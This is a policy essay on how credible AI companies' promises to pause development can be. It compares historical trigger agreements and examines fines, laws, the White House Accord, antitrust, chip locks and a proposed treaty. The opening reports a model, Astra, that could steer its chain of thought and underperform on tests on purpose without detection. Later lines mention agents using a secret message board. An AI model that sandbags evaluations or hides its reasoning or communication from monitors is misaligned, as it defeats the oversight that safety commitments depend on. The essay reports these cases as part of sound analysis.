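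OpenAI announced its two-week summer pause in reinforcement learning after it had ended, and its October restart three weeks after it happened. A competitor that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did therefore could not have known when to start or stop.

Engineers could repair the causes of both incidents, but Astra also had a problem they could not simply patch. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI told it to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without being caught. That ability would seriously weaken any promise that depends on test results. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules, and the company found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code. OpenAI disclosed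 the problem, said it was still investigating, and released the model.

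## What happened to pre-agreed triggers outside AI

AI companies write their own triggers, judge whether a model has met them and decide what to do next, which may be why their promises to pause have been weak. If so, commitments outside AI should be kept when an outside party carries out the consequence, and broken when the bound party has to impose it on itself. Six agreements that named their triggers in advance allow a rough test. In five, events later reached the trigger, and in the sixth, embryo research came within a day of it.

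### Budget cuts that Congress could rewrite

By 1985 the US federal deficit had grown to $212 billion. Congress and President Reagan could not agree on how to reduce it, so they agreed on yearly limits instead. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit of $171.9 billion for the 1986 fiscal year, falling to zero by 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to order automatic cuts, half from defence and half from domestic programmes. The act exempted Social Security and many other programmes from the cuts.

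The cuts, officially called a sequester, were supposed to be so unpleasant that Congress would find a better way to meet the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes one of the act's authors, who later said that the objective had been to have "the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". Congress could get round the act, the report explains, because the size of the cuts depended on a forecast made each August. The government could delay spending until after the period the forecast covered, or sell assets to improve a single year's figures.

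The act gave control of the trigger to the comptroller general, the head of Congress's audit office, who reviewed the forecasts and reported how much the president had to cut. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the comptroller general could not exercise this executive power because Congress could remove him from office. Under the act's fallback, the cuts would take effect only if Congress voted for them.

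In 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again by giving the director of the White House budget office the power to trigger them. By then, forecasters expected the 1988 deficit to exceed its target by more than $50 billion. The same law raised that target from $108 billion to $144 billion, which shrank the expected overshoot by $36 billion without reducing the deficit. It also raised the 1990 target from $36 billion to $100 billion and postponed the balanced budget until 1993.

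Automatic cuts took effect three times in the five years of deficit targets. They initially saved between $11.7 billion and $20 billion each time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, though some of the savings did not last. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, thinks lawmakers accepted the first cuts largely because they knew the size of those cuts when they passed the act. A company that promises an open-ended pause does not know how much it will have to give up.

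In 1990 Congress replaced the deficit targets with limits on annual spending and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits must not add to the deficit. A recession could push the deficit over a target through no fault of Congress, but the new rules mostly applied to Congress's own decisions. They also protected about $500 billion of savings that Congress had just agreed to, whereas the 1985 act was meant to force an agreement later. Over the next 11 years, automatic cuts took effect only twice, both for 1991. When two more were due in 2000, worth $6.8 billion and $10.5 billion, Congress and the president enacted provisions to prevent them.

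### Finance ministers judging one another

Members of the European Union (EU) agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits within 3 percent of national income. The European Commission, the EU's executive, watches the figures and recommends action, but the finance ministers of the member states decide whether to take it. After a long procedure, the ministers can fine a country that uses the euro.

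France and Germany had both exceeded the limit since 2002. In the autumn of 2003 the Commission found that neither had done enough to correct this, according to European Sources Online. It asked the ministers to give both countries formal notice, one of the last steps before a fine. On 25 November the proposal failed to win a majority. The ministers instead suspended the procedure and welcomed both countries' promise to get below 3 percent in 2005, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France* (2004).

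Escaping the procedure gave France and Germany more time to run deficits while their economies were weak. The other ministers had little reason to enforce it, since any of them might later want the same leniency. A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the suspension, but the court would not hear the complaint that the ministers had failed to give formal notice. The ministers therefore had to follow the procedure, but nobody could make them vote for the next step, and they never fined either country. DW's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004) reported that Germany's finance ministry welcomed the ruling and said there was "no automatism" in the procedure. Daniel Gros, who ran a policy research centre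 in Brussels, told VOA that the ministers still made the final decision on fines.

### A limit that laboratories took decades to reach

For decades, scientists agreed not to grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At that age it has not begun to form a nervous system, so it cannot feel pain. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge (2022), in *The 14-day rule*, lists other reasons for choosing 14 days, including that a number is easy to understand and apply. He notes that the limit was also safe in practice, because no method at the time could keep an embryo alive for more than 7 days. Scientists who accepted the rule did not have to give up anything they could already do, and the same was true of the first AI companies to promise a pause.

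The 14-day limit on growing human embryos stopped no experiment until 2016, when two teams grew embryos for up to 13 days and then stopped to comply. They could have learned more by continuing, perhaps about why pregnancies fail or how birth defects arise. One of the teams worked in the United States, where the limit was a professional standard. At least a dozen countries, including Britain, had made it law, according to Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*.

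Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research withdrew the limit, which its guidelines had upheld. The new guidelines set no new maximum. They left open the possibility of longer experiments under special oversight, according to Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines*. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that the task force that wrote the new guidelines included some of the researchers involved in the 2016 work.

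Kathy Niakan, a biologist on the task force, said the change was "not a green light" and that longer experiments would be illegal in many places. She described it as a call for public discussion of the limit (Live Science, *Influential panel recommends removing '14-day rule' on lab-grown embryos*). A commentary from the Royal Society of Canada objected that this discussion should have happened before the limit was removed, and that countries without their own laws might become havens for the research.

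Defenders of the change can say that scientists had learned how useful longer experiments would be, which nobody could have known when the limit was theoretical. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. In both cases, the people who revised the rule had new information and stood to gain from the revision. The society could not change national laws, however, so a British laboratory still had to stop at 14 days.

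### A naval treaty that released its signatories

In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 14 inches. Japan refused to join, so the treaty included "escalator" clauses that loosened the limits if Japan did not respect them. The gun limit rose to 16 inches because Japan had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. A signatory could also exceed the tonnage limit if it judged this necessary for its security because an outside power was building bigger ships.

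By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships above the treaty limit, but Japan would not disclose its plans. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), a telegram sent to London on 8 March, the American government wanted to use an escalator clause and to have no new upper limit on the size of its ships, but admitted that it had "no completely convincing evidence" for the article about outside powers. Within weeks Britain and the United States had both announced that they would exceed the old limit. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Attitude of Great Britain and America*, the British note cited reports that Japan was building or had authorised larger battleships as the reason.

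The suspicion was correct. Japan had secretly begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. If Britain and the United States had waited for proof, they would have stayed within the limit while Japan built a ship nearly twice that size. Ignoring the trigger would have saved them money on shipbuilding, but they feared a stronger Japanese navy more than they wanted the savings.

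The treaty did not collapse at once. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported that April that France was keeping to 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher. The parties later agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons, and the arrangement lasted until war ended it in 1939. Meanwhile, Japanese naval circles were saying that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did, so each side could say it was building in response to the other. A similar escape clause in a pause agreement would let companies resume work because of rumours about a rival.

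### Sanctions that returned unless the Security Council stopped them

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations lifted sanctions in return. The countries that negotiated the deal wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke it. But any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution, and Russia or China might have done so.

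The negotiators solved this by changing what the Council would vote on. If a party to the deal reported "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it did not, the old sanctions came back automatically (UN News, 2025). Britain, France or the United States could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not veto their return.

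Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025. They had some reason to hold back, since sanctions might end what remained of Iran's cooperation with inspectors. They had offered to delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. But they could not wait long, because without an extension their power to restore the sanctions would expire on 18 October.

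On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the sanctions relief. A week later a proposal for a six-month delay failed by 4 votes to 9, with two abstentions, according to FDD (2025), a think tank that had opposed the nuclear deal. The sanctions returned that weekend.

Russia said there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for using snapback (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the objection that the Europeans had skipped a 35-day process for settling disputes. Neither objection could stop the sanctions without enough votes in the Council. But even an automatic clause depends on agreement about who may invoke it. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, it failed because most of the Council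 said it was no longer a party and so had no right to.

The sanctions returned on schedule but did not make Iran comply. Iran responded by moving to suspend an agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

### Bonds that a regulator cancelled in an evening

After the financial crisis of 2008, banks began selling bonds that could lose all their value if the bank got into serious trouble. Buyers accepted the risk in return for interest, which reached 9.75 percent on some of Credit Suisse's bonds. The law firm Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-Down and Conversion Triggers* (2023) describes two kinds of trigger in those bonds. One was a fall in the bank's capital below a set ratio. The other was a decision by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, that the bank could not survive without cancelling the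 bonds or without extraordinary government support.

On Sunday 19 March 2023, after customers withdrew huge sums, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. That afternoon Credit Suisse urged FINMA not to declare that the trigger had been met. The bank said it was short of cash, not capital, and that cancelling the bonds would be a gift of about 16 billion francs to the buyer's shareholders. At 8 p.m. the government gave FINMA an emergency power to cancel the bonds, and at 10:01 p.m. FINMA ordered the bank to cancel them. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* takes this sequence from a later court judgment.

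The bondholders lost about 16.5 billion francs and had no chance to prevent it, but FINMA had strong reasons to act. According to the legal commentary in CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), if FINMA had not acted, the takeover would have failed or the state would have had to offer UBS a larger guarantee.

In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the trigger had not been met, because Credit Suisse still had the capital that regulators required and the government's support had only provided cash (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court also found the emergency power unconstitutional. CDBF's commentary calls the reasoning about the trigger formalistic, because the market had lost confidence in the bank and the authorities believed it could not survive the weekend without a large injection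 of capital.

FINMA and UBS appealed, and the bonds remain worthless until the Federal Supreme Court decides, as Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains. The case was still pending on 22 October 2026. In a ruling published that month, the Supreme Court found that the government had lawfully cut Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. A commentator in Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) saw the ruling as support for the government's handling of the crisis, but the bonuses and the bonds raise different legal questions.

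### Whether an outside enforcer makes the difference

| Agreement and trigger | Who decided it was met | Gain from ignoring it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget cuts: forecast deficit above target | Comptroller general, then White House budget director | Congress avoids unpopular cuts | Three rounds of cuts; Congress raised the targets in 1987 and replaced them in 1990 |
| EU deficits: above 3 percent of national income | Finance ministers, on the Commission's advice | France and Germany avoid a step towards fines | Ministers suspended the procedure; no fines |
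| Embryo research: 14 days of growth | Laboratories, and regulators where it was law | New knowledge about early development | Teams stopped at 13 days in 2016; the scientific society dropped the limit in 2021 |
| Naval treaty: larger ships built outside the treaty | Each signatory for itself | Cheaper fleets, but a risk of being outgunned | Britain and the United States left the limit; a higher one followed |
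| Iran: significant breach of the nuclear deal | Any party to the deal | Iran keeps its relief; Europeans keep talks alive | Sanctions returned within weeks |
| Credit Suisse bonds: bank unable to survive alone | FINMA | Bondholders keep 16.5 billion francs | FINMA cancelled the bonds; a court later ruled the trigger unmet |

The hypothesis fits Iran and Credit Suisse, where outsiders imposed a consequence that the losing side opposed. It also fits the American budget fairly well, since Congress accepted some cuts but changed the targets when they became too hard to meet.

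The European case counts against the hypothesis, because the decision to punish France and Germany belonged to the other governments, and they still declined to act. The embryo case also fits it poorly, because in 2016 a team with no legal duty to stop did so anyway, although the profession later changed the rule. In the naval case, the signatories readily carried out the consequence themselves, because it let them do what they already wanted.

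Whether the enforcer wants to act therefore seems to matter more than whether it is an outsider. FINMA wanted to rescue a bank, and the Europeans wanted to put pressure on Iran before their power expired. The EU's finance ministers had no similar reason to punish France or Germany.

It also matters what happens by default if nobody acts. Sanctions on Iran returned when the Security Council failed to agree, while France and Germany escaped penalties when the EU's ministers failed to agree. But an automatic consequence is not enough if the people who will suffer from it can cancel it. The American spending cuts were also automatic, yet Congress and the president could change them by passing an ordinary law. Iran's supporters could not keep the sanctions relief without the consent of the countries that wanted to end it, which is one reason to consider copying the clause in an AI treaty.

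By this standard, the AI companies' policies are weak, since development continues unless the company stops itself. A regulator or a rival government might be more willing to enforce a pause, but an enforcer that benefits from the trigger may use it wrongly, as happened with Credit Suisse's bonds. A government that wanted to slow a foreign competitor could likewise declare a model dangerous on thin evidence. The Swiss court took two and a half years to rule against FINMA, and an AI company that waited that long to overturn a mistaken pause could lose its lead permanently.

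Six cases cannot establish much, particularly since they are well-known disputes and not a random sample. Almost any explanation with two or three conditions will fit so few cases. The sample also leaves out every agreement whose trigger was never met. Some of those may have been the most successful, because the threat alone led everyone to comply, as the American senators hoped theirs would.

The stakes are also different in AI, because a developer that ignored a trigger might pull so far ahead that nobody could punish it afterwards. None of the parties in these earlier cases could have become that powerful by ignoring theirs. France and Germany gained some room in their budgets, and the embryo researchers could have gained a discovery. Even a nuclear weapon would not have protected Iran from sanctions, since North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006.

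## Laws, outside evaluators and penalties

A law or contract can take an if-then commitment partly out of the hands of the company that made it. An outside body can decide whether a model has met the trigger. The consequence can be automatic, as with the UN sanctions on Iran, so that the company needs permission to continue. Or the law or contract can leave the company able to break its promise but penalize it for doing so. By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force on the most capable AI models, and New York's was about to take effect. These laws rely mainly on penalties.

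### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company gains G by continuing when it has promised to pause. There is a probability p that someone catches it, and it then pays a penalty F. On average it expects to pay pF, so breaking the promise is not worthwhile if

F ≥ G/p.

If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a gain of 1 requires a penalty of at least 2, and a gain of 10 requires a penalty of at least 20. A penalty that legislators chose when models were weak may therefore be far too small once a model reaches the trigger.

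This assumes that the company keeps its gain even if caught. If the regulator can also shut the model down quickly enough to take the gain away, the condition becomes F ≥ G(1 − p)/p. With a gain of 10 and a 50 percent chance of detection, the minimum penalty falls from 20 to 10. With a 90 percent chance, it falls from about 11 to about 1.

Delay also weakens fines as a deterrent. If a case takes three years, and the company values money a year from now at 80 percent of money today, a fine of 20 deters it about as much as an immediate fine of 10.

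The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Three percent of a year's revenue is about eleven days' worth. If a violation had a 50 percent chance of being detected, the largest fine would deter a company only if it stood to gain less than about five and a half days' revenue from the violation.

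A hypothetical company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, would face a maximum fine of about $1.1 billion. If a three-month pause would lose it $3.65 billion, a tenth of its annual revenue, the fine would have to be $7.3 billion to deter it from skipping the pause, nearly seven times the maximum. The fine deters a fast-growing company even less, because the limit depends on the previous year's revenue. If the company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of its current revenue.

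A fine of this size could still make a company write a safety report or disclose an accident, which might cost it a few million dollars, but is much less likely to make it give up its lead.

### What the laws require

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It does not specify a capability at which a developer must pause. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself and can ask the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to the same 3 percent.

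The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to an if-then commitment. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must submit a safety framework that meets the code's criteria, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce the risks before proceeding. This is a conditional pause, but the company sets the standard for acceptable risk and applies it to its own model. A company can also decline to sign and show its compliance in another way, as Meta chose to do.

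California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including for models they use only internally. A developer whose framework promises a pause could therefore break the law by continuing, but other developers have no duty to pause. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The invented company above earns that much in less than 15 minutes, and deterring it would take $7.3 billion in penalties, or 7,300 violations at the maximum.

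New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Rule | Does it require a pause? | Can a company rewrite its framework first? |
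|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not automatically, though the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal | The Act's own duties would still apply |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the company itself judges the risk unacceptable | Yes, if it explains the change and still meets the code's criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the company's framework does | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
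| New York's RAISE Act | Only if the company's framework does | Yes, under rules modelled on California's |

The federal government has asked for access to new models but has not claimed the power to stop them. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), a June order asks developers to let the government see advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days.

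A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises only that it "may consider" a pause is unlikely to break that promise by continuing development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. OpenAI and a watchdog group have already disagreed about whether the company followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

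A bigger weakness is that companies can rewrite their frameworks. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it. A company in California can even explain a change up to 30 days after making it. The duty to give reasons is still useful, because some companies had weakened earlier commitments without publishing a list of changes, so outsiders had to find them by comparing the old and new texts.

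Legislators could fix much of this with a waiting period. If a weaker framework could not take effect until a year after publication, a company would have to weaken its commitments before it knew what its next model could do. The delay would also prolong harmful mistakes in a framework, so a regulator might need the power to approve urgent corrections.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 would go further than any of these laws because it would let the government stop a company's training regardless of the company's own framework.

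### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps toward slower development. The law firm Holland & Knight describes them in its analysis of the legal problems they raise. First, companies would admit independent evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They might limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they use AI to improve AI. They might also make an if-then commitment to each other by agreeing on capability checkpoints, where a model that could do something dangerous would have to pass further safety tests before development continued.

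The third step would bring in authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. He thought a shared system of testing before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself harder still.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI said it would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether staff followed safety rules, report incidents as they happened and give their own assessment of the models. An evaluator with this access could have seen OpenAI's agents using their secret message board in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

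Embedded evaluators increase p, the chance of detection, in the deterrence condition. If they raise it from 50 to 90 percent, the penalty needed to deter a gain of 10 falls from 20 to about 11. A penalty is still necessary, because a company that faces no consequence for continuing development can continue even when its evaluators detect it.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators station inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does. Evaluators invited by a company can report a problem but cannot stop a training run, and the company can end the arrangement. The company may also control what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study of its progress.

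A law could give evaluators much more influence by requiring companies to admit them and protecting their right to report to a regulator. It could also settle who chooses and pays them, since an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company, then called both xAI and SpaceXAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

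The Accord has four parts. Each company should monitor its AI models during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

None of this requires a company to pause. The Accord sets no capability threshold, and it leaves open what should happen if an auditor finds a company's controls inadequate and the company cannot fix them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may apply a different standard from a rival's auditor.

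The Accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, one critic argues that the Accord does not compel the companies to do anything and leaves their commercial incentives unchanged. In the Accord's main sentence, the signatories state what they "believe" each company "should" do, so no company can be caught violating it. The critic had negotiated agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investments, and the law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

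That criticism is slightly too harsh about the wording. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also includes "each of our companies are committed to doing this". So the signatories did make a promise, although nobody can sue them for breaking it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, was more favourable and called the Accord "nonzero Actual Progress". Trump had previously dismissed fears of catastrophe from AI as a hoax, and his officials had distrusted many of the groups best qualified to evaluate models because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Trump had now endorsed outside evaluation, and the Accord left room for turning its provisions into law.

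The administration later added some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they may find it much harder to learn what the auditor found.

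### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

A company can normally pause by itself without breaking American antitrust law. Agreeing with competitors to pause is riskier. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

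If five AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety argument would probably not save an agreement that a court placed in the first group. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

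Antitrust law creates the most difficulty for promises to pause only if rivals do the same. A company that commits to pause if its own model reaches a threshold hasn't made an agreement with anyone. If it offers to pause when its rivals do, and they accept, they may have formed an illegal agreement. Yet a company that fears losing its lead is more likely to keep a promise that depends on its rivals also pausing.

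Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the essay, the public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, and the employees' July letter. They argue that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

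The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement existed. The executives publicly endorsed a slower pace but did not agree on a speed or a date, and Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, though, because a company that loses a private antitrust suit must pay three times the damage it caused.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that leading companies might use both to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed enough cooperation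 on safety, and offered to meet any company with a concern.

They are probably right about much of what companies want to share. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break the law. Companies could similarly warn one another about jailbreaks or escaped agents. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. But a joint pause affects when companies release products and how good those products are, and the 2014 statement covered neither.

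The Justice Department can review a planned agreement and state whether it intends to sue, or the agencies can publish general guidance. Either would reassure companies about the agencies' plans and might persuade a judge, but customers and states could still sue. A secure waiver for a joint pause would therefore need an act of Congress that also covered those suits. To answer Ferguson's objection, Congress could limit the waiver to a stated trigger and a fixed period, and require an official to attend the companies' meetings.

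Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to put an AI exemption into the annual defence bill. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether companies needed an exemption at all.

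The White House Accord might help a little. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could be its most important provision if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. The companies would be unwise to rely on that, because in 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

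Companies would have less need of a waiver if the law required the pause, because each would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals. They can also safely ask for such a law. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs do not object to companies seeking regulation, or an exemption, from the government.

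### Bonds and control of chips

A company could make its promise more credible by depositing money with a neutral third party and losing it if an independent panel found that it had failed to pause. Such a bond must meet the same condition as a fine, but the panel can collect it at once, even if the company has spent everything else. But the company would have to deposit the money years before anyone needed it. If it deposited 2 units when the gain from defection was 1, it would have only a tenth of the 20 units needed when the gain reached 10.

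The company could instead deposit its own shares, which become more valuable as it grows. Suppose its owners hold shares worth 100 if it pauses and 110 if it continues, and there is a 50 percent chance that the panel catches a breach. The owners would have to risk at least 18 percent of their shares to remove the temptation to continue. If continuing would make the shares worth 150, they would have to risk two-thirds of them. If continuing would more than double the shares' value, even risking all of them would not be enough.

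Fines have a similar limit. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a large enough gain will outweigh any fine unless detection is nearly certain. Executives who expect their model to transform the economy may also doubt that anyone will be able to collect a fine. The threat of prison might deter them where fines would not, but prosecutors would have to prove who made which decisions, and juries may be reluctant to convict when experts disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

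Who should receive the forfeited money also needs some thought. If it goes to rivals, they will have a reason to make false accusations, and if a panel keeps it, the panel will have a reason to believe those accusations.

Control of computing hardware takes away a company's ability to continue. A cloud provider could agree in advance to suspend a customer's large training runs when an outside body reported that a model had met the trigger. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working or slow down unless someone regularly renews a digital licence. The pause would then happen if the licensing body did nothing, and a company could not avoid it by paying a fine.

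This is the device most likely to hold once defection is very valuable, because the lock does not have to be strengthened as the gain from defecting rises. But a larger gain would justify spending more on breaking the lock or finding unlicensed chips. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it would not depend on a cloud provider that could refuse it service. Cloud providers that serve other developers may own part of the company they are supposed to cut off, and would also lose its business.

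The lock would also have to distinguish a dangerous training run from ordinary customer use, or a false alarm could shut down services that hospitals and businesses use. It would have to take effect before training finished. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a company with a finished model could keep using it on whatever hardware it still controlled.

Someone must also be willing to withhold the licence. An American agency could lock American companies' chips, but it might hesitate while developers in other countries continued training.

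## A treaty that would pause development when a trigger is met

A government that could lock its own companies' chips would still worry about developers in rival countries. A treaty could require developers in all these countries to stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let developers keep building AI under supervision until public testers found a model too dangerous. Governments would then have to pause that model's development.

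### What the treaty would require

The authors think the treaty can work only if the United States and China both join. Ideally, it would cover both military and civilian models, whether built by companies or governments. AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, would make most of the decisions. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set one up. China had no single official institute when the paper appeared, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared the work.

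Supervision would begin at a threshold of training compute, for which the proposal gives no figure. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute, and they could add other measures. Above the threshold, an institute or another public body would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and safety procedures.

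The institutes would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. They could ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. The paper cites nuclear power, where the American regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

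These terms contain two different standards, which conflict when the evidence is inconclusive. After a result like the Boston laboratory trial's, an institute could not be convinced that a model was safe, but it could not determine that the model was dangerous either. The treaty doesn't make clear whether the developer would then have to stop.

To check compliance, governments would make chip sellers report their sales and cloud providers identify their customers. They would also study customs and financial records, use satellites to look for data centres, and inspect sites. The authors suggest that an international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but each government would still be responsible for stopping its own developers.

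The treaty has no rule for ending a pause. The institute that found the danger could presumably withdraw its finding once the developer had better safeguards, but the proposal doesn't specify whether other countries' institutes would have to agree.

### Where earlier proposals agreed and differed

Scholefield and colleagues based the treaty on a review of proposals published since 2023. In most of these, training compute determines which models need attention, and the researchers accept that any limit will need regular revision. One proposal would have governments review the limit at least once a year, while other researchers recommend a review every couple of months.

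The proposed thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, 10,000 times as many. Some proposals would also let a joint international laboratory train models larger than anyone else would be allowed to train, though Scholefield and colleagues' proposal includes no such exemption. Wasil and others argue that such a laboratory could attract experts to the body overseeing the agreement.

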